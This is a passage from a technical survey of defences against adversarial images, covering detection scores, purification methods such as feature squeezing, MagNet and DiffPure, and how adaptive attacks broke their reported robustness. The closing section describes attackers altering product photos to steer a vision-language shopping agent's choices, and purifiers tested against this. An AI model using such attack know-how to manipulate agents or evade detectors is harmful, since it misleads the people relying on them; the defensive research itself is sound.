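Ma and colleagues measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, while in ordinary space, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. The number of dimensions is therefore ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 for the sheet and ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 for the space. Counting training images instead of area gives a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around any input. The usual estimate is

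LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹,

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and r_k is the distance to the furthest of the k neighbours. The logarithms are zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the result positive.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than normal data for two reasons. An attack can change every pixel, so it can move an input in directions in which normal data hardly vary. The neighbours of an adversarial example are also likely to come from several classes, which together span more dimensions than one class does.

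The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) draws 100 normal images at random instead of searching the whole training set. At every layer, it finds the 20 or 30 of these images nearest to the input and uses them to estimate the LID. A logistic regression then combines the estimates from all the layers. On CIFAR-10, the LID separated Carlini-Wagner examples from normal images only in the later layers, and most clearly at the network's final output.

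With so few images, the estimate may mostly detect whether an input belongs to a tight group, and it probably doesn't measure dimension in the strict sense. A random set of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures has about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of a normal cat picture must include about ten pictures of other things. If ten cats are at distance 1 and ten other pictures are at distance 10, the LID is 0.87. If an adversarial example lies between classes, with ten neighbours at distance 5 and ten at distance 8, the LID is 4.3.

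### A worked example with three neighbours

Suppose each of three inputs has only three training images to compare with, all from its predicted class. For input A, the distances are 1, 2 and 4. With σ = 3, its kernel density is

(e^(−1/9) + e^(−4/9) + e^(−16/9)) / 3 = (0.895 + 0.641 + 0.169) / 3 = 0.57.

The logarithms for its LID are ln(1/4) = −1.386, ln(2/4) = −0.693 and ln(4/4) = 0. Their average is −0.693, so the LID is 1/0.693, or 1.44. The same calculation gives the LIDs of the other two inputs.

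| Input | Distances | Average distance | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 | 0.57 | 1.44 |
| B | 2, 2.4, 2.6 | 2.33 | 0.55 | 8.76 |
| C | 5, 10, 20 | 11.67 | 0.02 | 1.44 |

If A is normal, density exposes only C and LID exposes only B. LID depends only on the ratios between the distances to a point's neighbours, so moving every neighbour five times further away doesn't change it. Ma and colleagues argue for LID with an example like B, in which a normal point with an LID of 1.53 and an adversarial point with an LID of 4.36 have the same density and average distance to their neighbours.

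They also compared the scores on real attacks. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 from a logistic regression trained separately for each score and attack.

| Attack | Kernel density | Random switching | Both | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.9% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| Iterated FGSM, stopped at the boundary | 68.4% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| Iterated FGSM, 50 steps | 98.7% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
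| Saliency-map attack | 85.8% | 87.4% | 88.9% | 95.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.4% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% |

LID did best against every attack. FGSM was the hardest attack to detect here, even though some other detectors easily recognise its large pixel changes. Evidently, a large pixel change doesn't guarantee an unusual embedding.

A deployed detector would probably do worse than these figures, because Ma and colleagues discarded the images that the classifier got wrong without an attack. On CIFAR-10 these made up 15% of the test images and are likely to include many of the unusual pictures that cause false alarms.

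### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, although normal embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to the spread of the data. Their score is

M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

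Here μ_c is the average embedding of class c. The covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share, describes how embeddings spread around their class averages. An input with a very negative score is suspicious.

Suppose normal embeddings have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. Moving an embedding by 1 from its class average adds 1/4 = 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the first direction and 1/0.01 = 100 in the second. Either move would add 1 to the squared Euclidean distance.

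The score assumes that each class's embeddings form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues note that this assumption gives the same formula for label probabilities as a classifier's usual last layer. That doesn't prove the embeddings are Gaussian, but labelling each image by the nearest class average, using this distance, was about as accurate as the network's own labels.

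The formula uses the closest class, whether or not the classifier predicted it. An altered dog image whose embedding stays among those of other dog images therefore gets a normal score, even if the classifier labels it a cat.

Lee and colleagues refine the score in two ways. They nudge each input with a small FGSM-like step that makes its score more normal, which tends to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. They also compute the score at several layers and take a weighted sum of the results. With photographs of house numbers as the abnormal inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, the basic score detected 54.5% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. The nudge alone raised this to 92.3%, the extra layers alone to 91.5%, and both together to 96.4%.

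The full method caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 at the same false-positive rate, and LID caught 82.9%. The LID result is a useful check on the AUC of 98.9% in the table above, although the two experiments used different networks. A detector can have an excellent AUC and still miss a sizeable share of attacks at a threshold someone might use.

### The neighbours' labels

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses the labels of the nearest training images instead of their distances. An altered image of a dog should still resemble a dog in the network's early layers, so its nearest neighbours there should be dogs. If the network classifies the image as a cat, the neighbours' labels probably change somewhere between the early and late layers, so the method searches for neighbours at every layer.

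The nonconformity of a label is the number of neighbours, over all layers, with a different label. If a network has three layers and the method finds three neighbours at each, the nonconformity can range from 0 to 9.

| Layer | Neighbours | Votes against "cat" | Votes against "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | dog, dog, dog | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | dog, dog, cat | 2 | 1 |
| Last | cat, cat, cat | 0 | 3 |
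| Total | | 5 | 4 |

The method then compares these totals with those of held-out normal images. If 12 out of 1,000 such images have a nonconformity of 5 or more with their correct labels, the credibility of "cat" is 1.2%. If 20 have a nonconformity of 4 or more, the credibility of "dog" is 2%. The method chooses "dog", but its low credibility indicates that the training data support neither answer well.

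Rejecting every input with a credibility below 5% rejects at most about 5% of normal inputs, provided those inputs resemble the held-out ones. A person can also inspect the neighbours, which are actual training images.

Papernot and McDaniel report that credibility was below 10% on geometrically altered images and images from classes outside the training data, while an ordinary network's confidence was 20% to 50%. Adversarial examples from existing attacks also had low credibility. Credibility should be a weaker signal for PGD than for attacks that keep the L1 or L2 change small, judging by the neighbours that Pócoš and colleagues found.

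### Searching billions of web images

*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019) replaces the input with its nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings in a database of about 50 billion web images. The defence classifies these neighbours and combines the predictions, sometimes giving some neighbours more weight than others. It never uses the classifier's prediction for the suspicious image itself, so an attack succeeds only if it changes which neighbours the defence finds.

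One approach is to approximate the manifold of natural images with a very large sample of them. But adding images reduces the distance to the nearest one only slowly. If images are spread evenly over a k-dimensional surface, this distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), where N is the number of images. Fifty billion images is a million times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, but with k = 20, that increase only halves the distance. The variety of pictures on the web probably requires more than 20 dimensions, which makes the gain even smaller.

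According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, embeddings from earlier layers made the defence more robust but less accurate than those from later layers. The defence worked against PGD examples when the attacker didn't know about it, but not when the attacker knew the defence or the database. Robustness also depended substantially on how the researchers built the database.

### Which methods need adversarial examples

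All five methods use normal data as their reference, but some also learn from attacks.

| Method | What the defender needs adversarial examples for |
|---|---|
| Kernel density | Nothing on its own; combining it with the random-switching test |
| LID | Choosing the number of neighbours and weighting the layers |
| Mahalanobis distance | Weighting the layers |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Nothing |
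| Web-scale search | Nothing |

A detector trained on one attack can fail on another. When Ma and colleagues trained the random-switching detector on FGSM examples and tested it on 50-step iterated FGSM, its AUC was 2.65%, compared with 97.3% when it was trained on the iterated attack. FGSM examples tend to make the outputs of the randomly altered networks differ more than usual, so the detector learned to treat large differences as a sign of attack. Fifty steps push an image so far past the decision boundary that the outputs differ less than they do on normal images, so the detector ranked nearly all of these attacks as safer than normal inputs.

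LID did better in the same experiment, with AUCs of 82% to 93% against the other attacks after training only on FGSM. Lee and colleagues likewise report that their detector, trained on FGSM, could detect more complex attacks.

A later test casts doubt on how far this extends. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, rebuilt the Mahalanobis detector for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Against PGD on a ResNet-34 network, the detector had an AUC of 91.5% when tuned separately for each attack, but 13.1% without this tuning. The untuned version scored 98.3% on ConvNeXt, a more recent network, so it doesn't fail on every network. The test may understate the Mahalanobis detector's performance, either because the detector was a baseline for a competing one or because the ResNet-34 was less accurate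 than the other classifiers.

### Why most alarms can be false

Researchers, including Lee and colleagues, often report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5%. That false-positive rate is far too high for a service where attacks are rare. If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of them raises 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is real.

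In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

πD / ( πD + (1 − π)F ),

where D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. For half the alarms in the example to be real, F would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one normal input in 10,500. Researchers can hardly measure a rate that low on CIFAR-10, whose 10,000 test images would produce about one false alarm.

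The same detector is much more useful when attacks are common. If one input in ten is an attack, 68% of alarms are real. Many experiments use equal numbers of normal and adversarial images, which would make 95% of alarms real. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, therefore means little unless the share of attacks in the test is also known.

### Geometric scores on vision-language models

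Recent work applies the same scores to models that process both images and text. CLIP, for example, was trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. It can classify a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog".

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests four scores on CLIP and on ALBEF and TCL, which also merge image and text into a combined embedding. The scores are kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance and average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. The detector compares each input with normal reference images, using small random batches for the neighbour-based scores. The researchers set thresholds on a mixture of normal and adversarial examples.

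The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255, and some also changed one word or word fragment of the text. On CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, the neighbour score had an AUC of 99.65% on ImageNet against an attack on the image embedding. At the threshold that caught 95% of attacks, it flagged 1.6% of normal images. On ALBEF, the AUC on ImageNet depended on which embedding the attacker targeted.

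| Score | Attack on the image embedding | Attack on the combined embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Average neighbour distance | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| LID | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 81.4% |
| Kernel density | 96.8% | 66.8% |

All the scores except LID use only the image embedding, which may stay almost normal under an attack on the combined embedding. LID also uses the combined embedding, but it still did slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance.

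Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that an adversarial embedding should be further, on average, from a random normal embedding than another normal embedding would be. In these models, embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, and the researchers reason that attacks push them in directions where the embeddings of normal images vary little.

By moving inwards, an adversarial embedding could leave the manifold and still be closer to normal embeddings than they are to one another. For example, the centre of a hollow sphere of radius 1 is only 1 away from every point on the surface, while two random points on the surface are about 1.41 apart in high dimensions. Something like this may have happened with TCL. In a test on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the neighbour score had an AUC of only 32.9% against the attack on the combined embedding, so adversarial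 images tended to be closer to the normal images than other normal images were.

The attackers in these tests didn't take the detector into account. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attackers who did, and the neighbour score was much less reliable against them.

### Comparing images with descriptions of tampering

Krakover and colleagues use CLIP to protect other classifiers, without any access to them. Their detector computes the similarity between an image's CLIP embedding and those of ten short descriptions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It then combines the ten similarities into one score:

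s(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · (uⱼ(x) − mⱼ) / sⱼ.

Here uⱼ(x) is the similarity to description j, and mⱼ and sⱼ are its average and standard deviation over 200 normal images. The weights vⱼ come from the direction in which the similarities of those images vary most. Scoring an image takes about nine milliseconds.

The table gives AUCs for attacks on two Tiny-ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, it includes a standard noise estimate based on wavelets, which split an image into coarse and fine detail.

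| Attack | CLIP descriptions, Wide ResNet | Wavelet noise, Wide ResNet | CLIP descriptions, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.8% |
| PGD | 99.7% | 97.4% | 95.4% |
| AutoAttack | 99.8% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Square | 93.6% | 70.3% | 98.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.0% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| DeepFool | 77.6% | 50.1% | 63.5% |

A simple noise estimate works almost as well as CLIP against FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, so high scores on those attacks are weak evidence of a large model's value. CLIP does better than the noise estimate on the other three attacks. Krakover and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool to the shape of the perturbations, which follow the edges of objects and look less like noise. The perturbations' small size is another likely reason, since both attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

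The researchers say the detector needs no adversarial examples, but they used some when designing it. They chose the descriptions by hand according to how well each worked on a validation set. The choice made a large difference, since "A noisy image" hardly separated the two groups. They also compared ways of combining the similarities on a validation set that included attacks on one classifier, DeiT-Small. The AUCs they report for that validation set are identical to those in their main results for DeiT-Small, so the two sets of images may not have been separate. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector.

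### Counting suspicious features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) looks for particular features inside a vision-language model. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. Each autoencoder breaks the activity at one layer into 32,768 features, with at most 64 active for each token (here, a small piece of the image).

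To find the features that attacks activate, the researchers gave each feature i a score on each image:

scoreᵢ(x) = (largest activation) × log(1 + number of image tokens where it is active).

They averaged this over 100 adversarial images and over 800 normal ones, and kept the 256 features with the largest difference. For a new image, the detector computes the average number of these features active per token. It flags the image if this number is above a threshold, which is set so that only 2% of a separate set of 100 normal images exceed it. The full version averages the counts from three layers.

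On the same kinds of images and attacks as in training, the full version had an average precision of 97.7% and caught 97.0% of attacks. It also worked well on new attacks. With features selected on an older attack, a single late layer caught only 35% of the examples from one newer attack, but the three layers together caught 99%. The features that the attacks shared were mostly in the early layers, which respond to texture and edges.

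Changes in the normal images caused more trouble. When its features and threshold came from everyday photographs, the single-layer detector caught 92 of 100 attacks on medical images. Its precision was 69.1%, so it must have flagged about 41 of the 100 normal images, although the target was 2%. The three-layer version flagged about 13. A defender who sets a threshold on one source of images needs to check it again when the source changes.

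Even the 2% target is high for a service that receives few attacks, because it would mean about 20,000 false alarms per million inputs. Estimating a much lower rate would take far more than 100 normal images. The attackers in these experiments also didn't know about the detector.

### Comparing how the model responds to altered weights

All these scores depend on an adversarial input having unusual internal activity, which an attacker may be able to disguise. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead compare how predictions react to small changes in the model's weights. Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings. A change that weakens its recognition of wings should raise the loss on all the pictures it recognises this way. If the network calls an input an aeroplane for some other reason, the loss on that input should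 change independently of the others.

The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records each copy's loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, treating the original model's prediction as the new input's correct label. It then computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example. For image classifiers, one version averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average. A low result means no class of trusted examples accounts for the prediction.

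Keenan and colleagues mainly tested this on backdoors, and they call their evidence on adversarial examples preliminary. In a map of the correlations for one CIFAR-10 network, targeted PGD images grouped separately from normal images within each class.

The method takes much more computation than a single comparison of embeddings, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs already flagged by a detector that uses less computation. In the base-rate example, a second check that cleared 99% of the false alarms would reduce them from 50,000 to 500. It might clear fewer in practice, because both detectors may flag the same normal images as unusual.

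## Comparing an input with a cleaned copy of itself

A defender can compare an input x with a cleaned copy of itself instead of with training images. Let f be the classifier and g the cleaning step, which should keep what is normal in an image and discard the rest. A detector flags x if f(x) and f(g(x)) differ too much, while purification returns f(g(x)) without making the comparison.

Both methods fail if the perturbation remains after cleaning, because the classifier then makes the same mistake on both versions. A purifier may also give a wrong answer if cleaning damages a normal image.

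### Feature squeezing

According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), input spaces are often unnecessarily large, which gives an attacker many ways to alter an image. Feature squeezing limits these options with simple filters called squeezers. One reduces the number of brightness levels, another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and a third averages small patches with similar patches elsewhere in the image.

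The detector classifies the original and each squeezed copy, then computes

score(x) = max over squeezers s of Σₖ | pₖ(x) − pₖ(s(x)) |,

where pₖ is the probability of label k. If the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" are 0.9 and 0.1 for the original but 0.2 and 0.8 for a squeezed copy, the score is 1.4. If they only move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.90 and 0.10, it is 0.1. The main settings are the strength of each squeezer and the threshold for the score.

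Reducing 256 brightness levels to 8 leaves steps of about 36. If an attack brightens every pixel by 8, a pixel that goes from 140 to 148 rounds to 146 before and after the attack, so the change disappears. But a pixel that goes from 160 to 168 rounds to 146 before the attack and 182 after it, so the change grows to 36. If brightness values are spread evenly, about 22% of pixels cross a rounding boundary, and the average change after rounding is still 8.

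Handwritten digits suit this method much better. Nearly all their pixels are close to black or white, so rounding to two levels removes most small changes without harming the digit. This may be why *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a detection accuracy of 98.80% on digits but 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

Different squeezers work against different attacks, so the detector combines several. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that the detector caught examples from five well-known attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. The inventors acknowledged that squeezing alone did not reliably restore the correct label, and concentrated on detection.

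*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, readily evaded the combined detector with little visible distortion. These attacks probably push an image further past the decision boundary, so squeezing no longer moves it back across. The image and its squeezed copy then get the same wrong label, and the score stays low.

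### MagNet

*MagNet* (2017) learns from normal data how to clean images. It uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, usually after compressing it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should reproduce other normal images well and abnormal ones badly.

1. Pass the input x through an autoencoder to get g(x).
2. Reject x if the reconstruction error ‖x − g(x)‖ is above a threshold.
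3. Otherwise, pass x through an autoencoder called the reformer and classify the result.

Another check compares the classifier's probabilities for the input x and its cleaned copy g(x), as feature squeezing does. The defender uses normal images to set each threshold, based on how many false alarms are acceptable.

The detector is meant to catch large perturbations, and the reformer to remove small ones. How well this works depends on how much detail the autoencoders preserve. They reproduce the perturbation if they reproduce everything, but if they preserve too little, they blur normal images. This raises the reconstruction errors of normal images and forces the defender to set a higher threshold.

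MagNet's designers recognised that an attacker with full knowledge of the defence would be hard to stop. They proposed using a varied set of autoencoders, so that an attacker who knew the method wouldn't know which were in use. But *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) found that adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the defence fooled MagNet more than 99% of the time, with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed without the defence. It also found that APE-GAN, a similar defence, failed every time.

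MagNet doesn't learn from any particular attack, but it still fails against some, even when the attacker doesn't know about it. It had withstood Carlini-Wagner examples with a small L2 change, including high-confidence ones. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) instead limited the L1 change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. They made their examples on an undefended network, and these easily bypassed MagNet on both digits and CIFAR-10.

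### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two defences from 2018 use generative models of normal images. PixelDefend uses a model that predicts each pixel value from the pixels before it. The defence goes through the image in order and replaces each value xᵢ with the most probable value nearby:

x̂ᵢ = the v that maximises p(v | x̂₁, …, x̂ᵢ₋₁), subject to |v − xᵢ| ≤ r.

The main setting is r, the largest change the defence may make to a pixel. If r is smaller than the attacker's limit, the defence can't fully reverse the attack's largest changes. If r is much larger, the defence may replace unusual but genuine details with more typical ones.

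Defense-GAN uses an image generator G, like the one in Song and colleagues' attack. It searches for the list of input numbers z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²,

then classifies G(z) instead of x. The main settings are the number of search steps and the number of random starting points. A short search may end with an image that doesn't match the input, while a long one may begin to reproduce the perturbation. The output also loses anything that G cannot draw, which is a greater problem for varied photographs than for digits.

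Neither defence removes mistakes the classifier makes on normal-looking images. For example, if Defense-GAN used the same generator as Song and colleagues, it could reproduce one of their adversarial digits exactly, and the classifier would still get it wrong.

### DiffPure

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) cleans an input in two stages using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images.

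1. Add random noise z, which gives x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z. The number ᾱ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the noise level t increases.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, then classify the result.

The main setting is t*, the noise level at which the first stage stops. Suppose √ᾱ is 0.95 there. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.31 and a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.06, so the noise in each pixel is typically about five times as large as the perturbation.

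*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) explains why more noise isn't always better. As the noise increases, the distributions of adversarial and normal images become more alike, which makes the attack harder to distinguish and easier to remove. But the noise also hides the shapes that identify the object, so the denoiser may produce a clean picture of something else.

Purification lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures, even at the usual noise levels. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports that a classifier without purification was 95.1% accurate on 510 unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures. DiffPure reduced this to 89.0% with one run per picture. Combining 50 runs per picture raised it to 93.3%.

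Purification can also be slow. Nguyen and colleagues found that DiffPure took 4.1 seconds per ImageNet picture on a powerful graphics processor, and that a later method that repeats the process took 47 seconds. Their own method took 1.1 seconds. They report that it kept 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, which they describe as a record.

### Why the first measurements were too high

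A gradient attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the gradient is misleading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the same conference, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Seven relied on misleading gradients. The researchers used attacks that corrected for this and broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly.

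Some cleaning steps block the gradient. When a filter rounds brightness values, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The attack then has no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger change might cause an error. JPEG compression also involves rounding. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Keep It Real*, using a smooth approximation that gave the attack useful gradients. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier with JPEG compression applied to its inputs fell to 5.2% on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and to 0.2% with 8/255.

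Randomised defences make the gradient noisy. DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so a direction that raises the loss in one run may not raise it in the next. Evaluators usually average the gradient over many runs, but this only partly solves the problem.

Evaluators are more likely to approximate the gradient when a defence has many denoising steps, because an exact calculation has to pass back through every step and storing all the intermediate results takes a great deal of memory. DiffPure's original evaluation therefore used an approximation. Du and colleagues calculated the exact gradient by recomputing intermediate results when they needed them, which roughly doubled the time but kept memory use constant.

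Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If an evaluator runs the defence repeatedly and counts the attack as successful after the first wrong answer, some of the successes will be due only to unlucky noise. Du and colleagues therefore saved the attacked images and classified each one again, combining 50 fresh runs of the purifier.

### DiffPure on CIFAR-10 from 2022 to 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a system classifies correctly under attack. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy, from the original paper's result to the exact-gradient tests by Du and colleagues. DiffAttack is an earlier attack designed for diffusion purifiers.

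| Evaluation | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, approximated gradients | L∞, 8/255 | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack, as first reported | L∞, 8/255 | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, rechecked with 50 runs per image | L∞, 8/255 | 61.57% |
| Exact gradients, PGD with adaptive steps | L∞, 8/255 | 42.75% |
| Exact gradients, PGD with fixed steps | L∞, 8/255 | 41.76% |
| Exact gradients, PGD with fixed steps | L2, 0.5 | 77.65% |

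*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) quotes three more estimates without restating the norm or budget: 46.84% from an evaluation with full gradients, 45.83% from another team, and 16.8% from an evaluation that controlled the defence's randomness. All three were responses to the original 70.64%, so they probably used the same budget.

Apart from the 16.8%, the lower estimates agree fairly well. With 510 images, sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so 42.75% is barely distinguishable from 46.84%. A common approximation that treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged makes a much larger difference. When Du and colleagues used it, DiffPure appeared to keep 86.08% accuracy at the same L∞ budget.

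The correction changes how purification compares with adversarial training. The original 70.64% would put DiffPure level with the best adversarially trained network in the earlier RobustBench table, while about 42% is close to the weakest. (The attacks differed, so this comparison is only approximate.)

Attacks with exact gradients also lowered the robust accuracy of other purifiers. On 100 ImageNet pictures with an L∞ budget of 4/255, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier to 22%, compared with the 40.93% reported in its original paper. Another purifier, which cleans images in 1,500 small random steps, had kept 54.90% on CIFAR-10 under approximated gradients. Du and colleagues needed a version with smoother activation functions to use exact gradients, and it kept only 6.08% under them. The smoother functions don't seem to explain the drop, since the same version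 still kept 49.80% under approximated gradients.

Liu and Wei measured how much of the protection comes from randomness by using the same random numbers in the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, their diffusion purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% when the attack averaged over the noise. With the random numbers fixed, it kept 23.7%.

The fixed-noise figure shows how much protection remains when the attacker knows which noise the purifier will draw. An attacker can't normally know this, so the figure understates the protection of a deployed purifier. The 59.3% may overstate it, since Du and colleagues' attack left a purifier of the same general type with 35.5%. However, the two purifiers may have used different settings.

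### Purified images don't return to the original

Liu and Wei found that purification moves adversarial images further from the originals, contrary to the intuitive explanation that it moves them back. For CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, the average L2 distance to the original was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. Visual similarity to the original also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796 on a standard measure where 1 means identical. They found that distance also increased with several attacks, with random noise and on ImageNet.

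Most of the variation in the output comes from the purifier's own randomness, which caused about 170 times as much variance as changing the input within a small neighbourhood. The best direction for an attack therefore varies from run to run. Perturbations made for two different sets of random numbers had an average correlation of only 0.08.

With the random numbers fixed, the purifier brings nearby images closer together. Liu and Wei call this compression and measure it as

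‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where η is a small random change to the image. A value of 0.2 means that two versions of an image end up a fifth as far apart as they started. The images move towards the purified version of the original, g(x), which is itself some distance from x.

The table gives results for one diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and fixed random numbers.

| Noise level t | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
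|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

At t = 100, a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.08 would shrink to about 0.25 if it were compressed as much as random noise. That is still larger than the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation of 0.169 on one CIFAR-10 network, which helps explain why most images remain vulnerable. Liu and Wei used this idea to predict robust accuracy from the compression rate and the smallest perturbations that fool the classifier. For this noise level they predicted 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%.

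Compression also depends on direction. In a simplified case where the data follow a Gaussian distribution, one denoising step of size h multiplies a perturbation by

1 − h/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of normal images in that direction. With h = 0.005, a perturbation shrinks by half in a direction with variance 0.01, but by only 0.5% in a direction with variance 1. Normal images vary little in directions that lead off the manifold, so purification mainly removes off-manifold changes. Liu and Wei found a similar pattern in real diffusion models. This fits the off-manifold account of ordinary attacks, and suggests that purification does little about errors on the manifold.

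Räber and colleagues studied purifiers that compress an image and rebuild it, and emphasised the realism of the result. The compression model must discard enough detail to remove the perturbation but keep enough for the object to remain recognisable. A realistic model replaces lost details with plausible ones, such as new leaf texture on a tree, so the result looks more like the classifier's training data.

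Räber and colleagues tested this on a model with adjustable realism. With ResNet-50 and an L∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet under attack was 26.7% at low realism and 39.0% at high realism. At 16/255, it fell to 2.9% and 6.4%. They conclude that realism itself makes attacks harder. However, they usually ran PGD for only ten steps, compared with 100 in Du and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, so a longer attack might narrow the gap between low and high realism.

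Liu and Wei found no consistent relationship between robustness and how closely a set of purified images matched the clean ones. They compared different diffusion methods and noise levels, whereas Räber and colleagues varied realism within one model, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Realism may help when other factors stay the same, but not enough to predict which of two different purifiers is stronger.

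### Weaknesses shared across purifiers

A defender might keep the choice of purifier secret or switch between several at random. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would help in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They made adversarial examples for a small diffusion purifier, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and tried them on eight other purifiers, ranging from a simple averaging filter and JPEG compression to DiffPure.

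Ordinary PGD examples, made without a purifier, led to errors on an average of 16% of images across the eight purifiers. Examples made for the small diffusion purifier led to errors on 79%. For DiffPure alone, the error rate rose from 6% to 64%. About 7% of purified images got a wrong label even without an attack, so some of these errors would have happened anyway.

All these systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knew, so the transfer rates would probably be lower against an unknown classifier. But the shared classifier can't explain the whole result, because examples made for the averaging filter with the same classifier caused errors on only 7% of images behind DiffPure.

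The researchers also mapped how each purifier's output responded to small random changes in the input. The maps overlapped, which suggests that different purifiers leave some of the same parts of an image open to attack. They showed that purifiers rarely restore the original values and more often smooth different perturbations into similar outputs. This agrees with Liu and Wei's finding about compression.

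### Purifying screenshots for AI agents

Some AI agents act on screenshots, for example by choosing a product on a web page. Anyone who supplies a picture for the page can try to influence the choice. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in front of an agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to pick the requested product out of five on each simulated shop page. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel, a change that was visible but left the product recognisable.

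The researchers designed the perturbations to survive the resizing and compression that websites often apply. Without a defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages, so it chose correctly on at most 23 (38%). The study's main purifier was a faster version of an existing diffusion method. With it, the agent chose correctly 85.0% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence. JPEG compression, added noise and fewer colour levels hardly helped. The agent chose correctly at most 40.0% of the time with these filters, at settings that reduced accuracy on unaltered pages no more than the purifier did.

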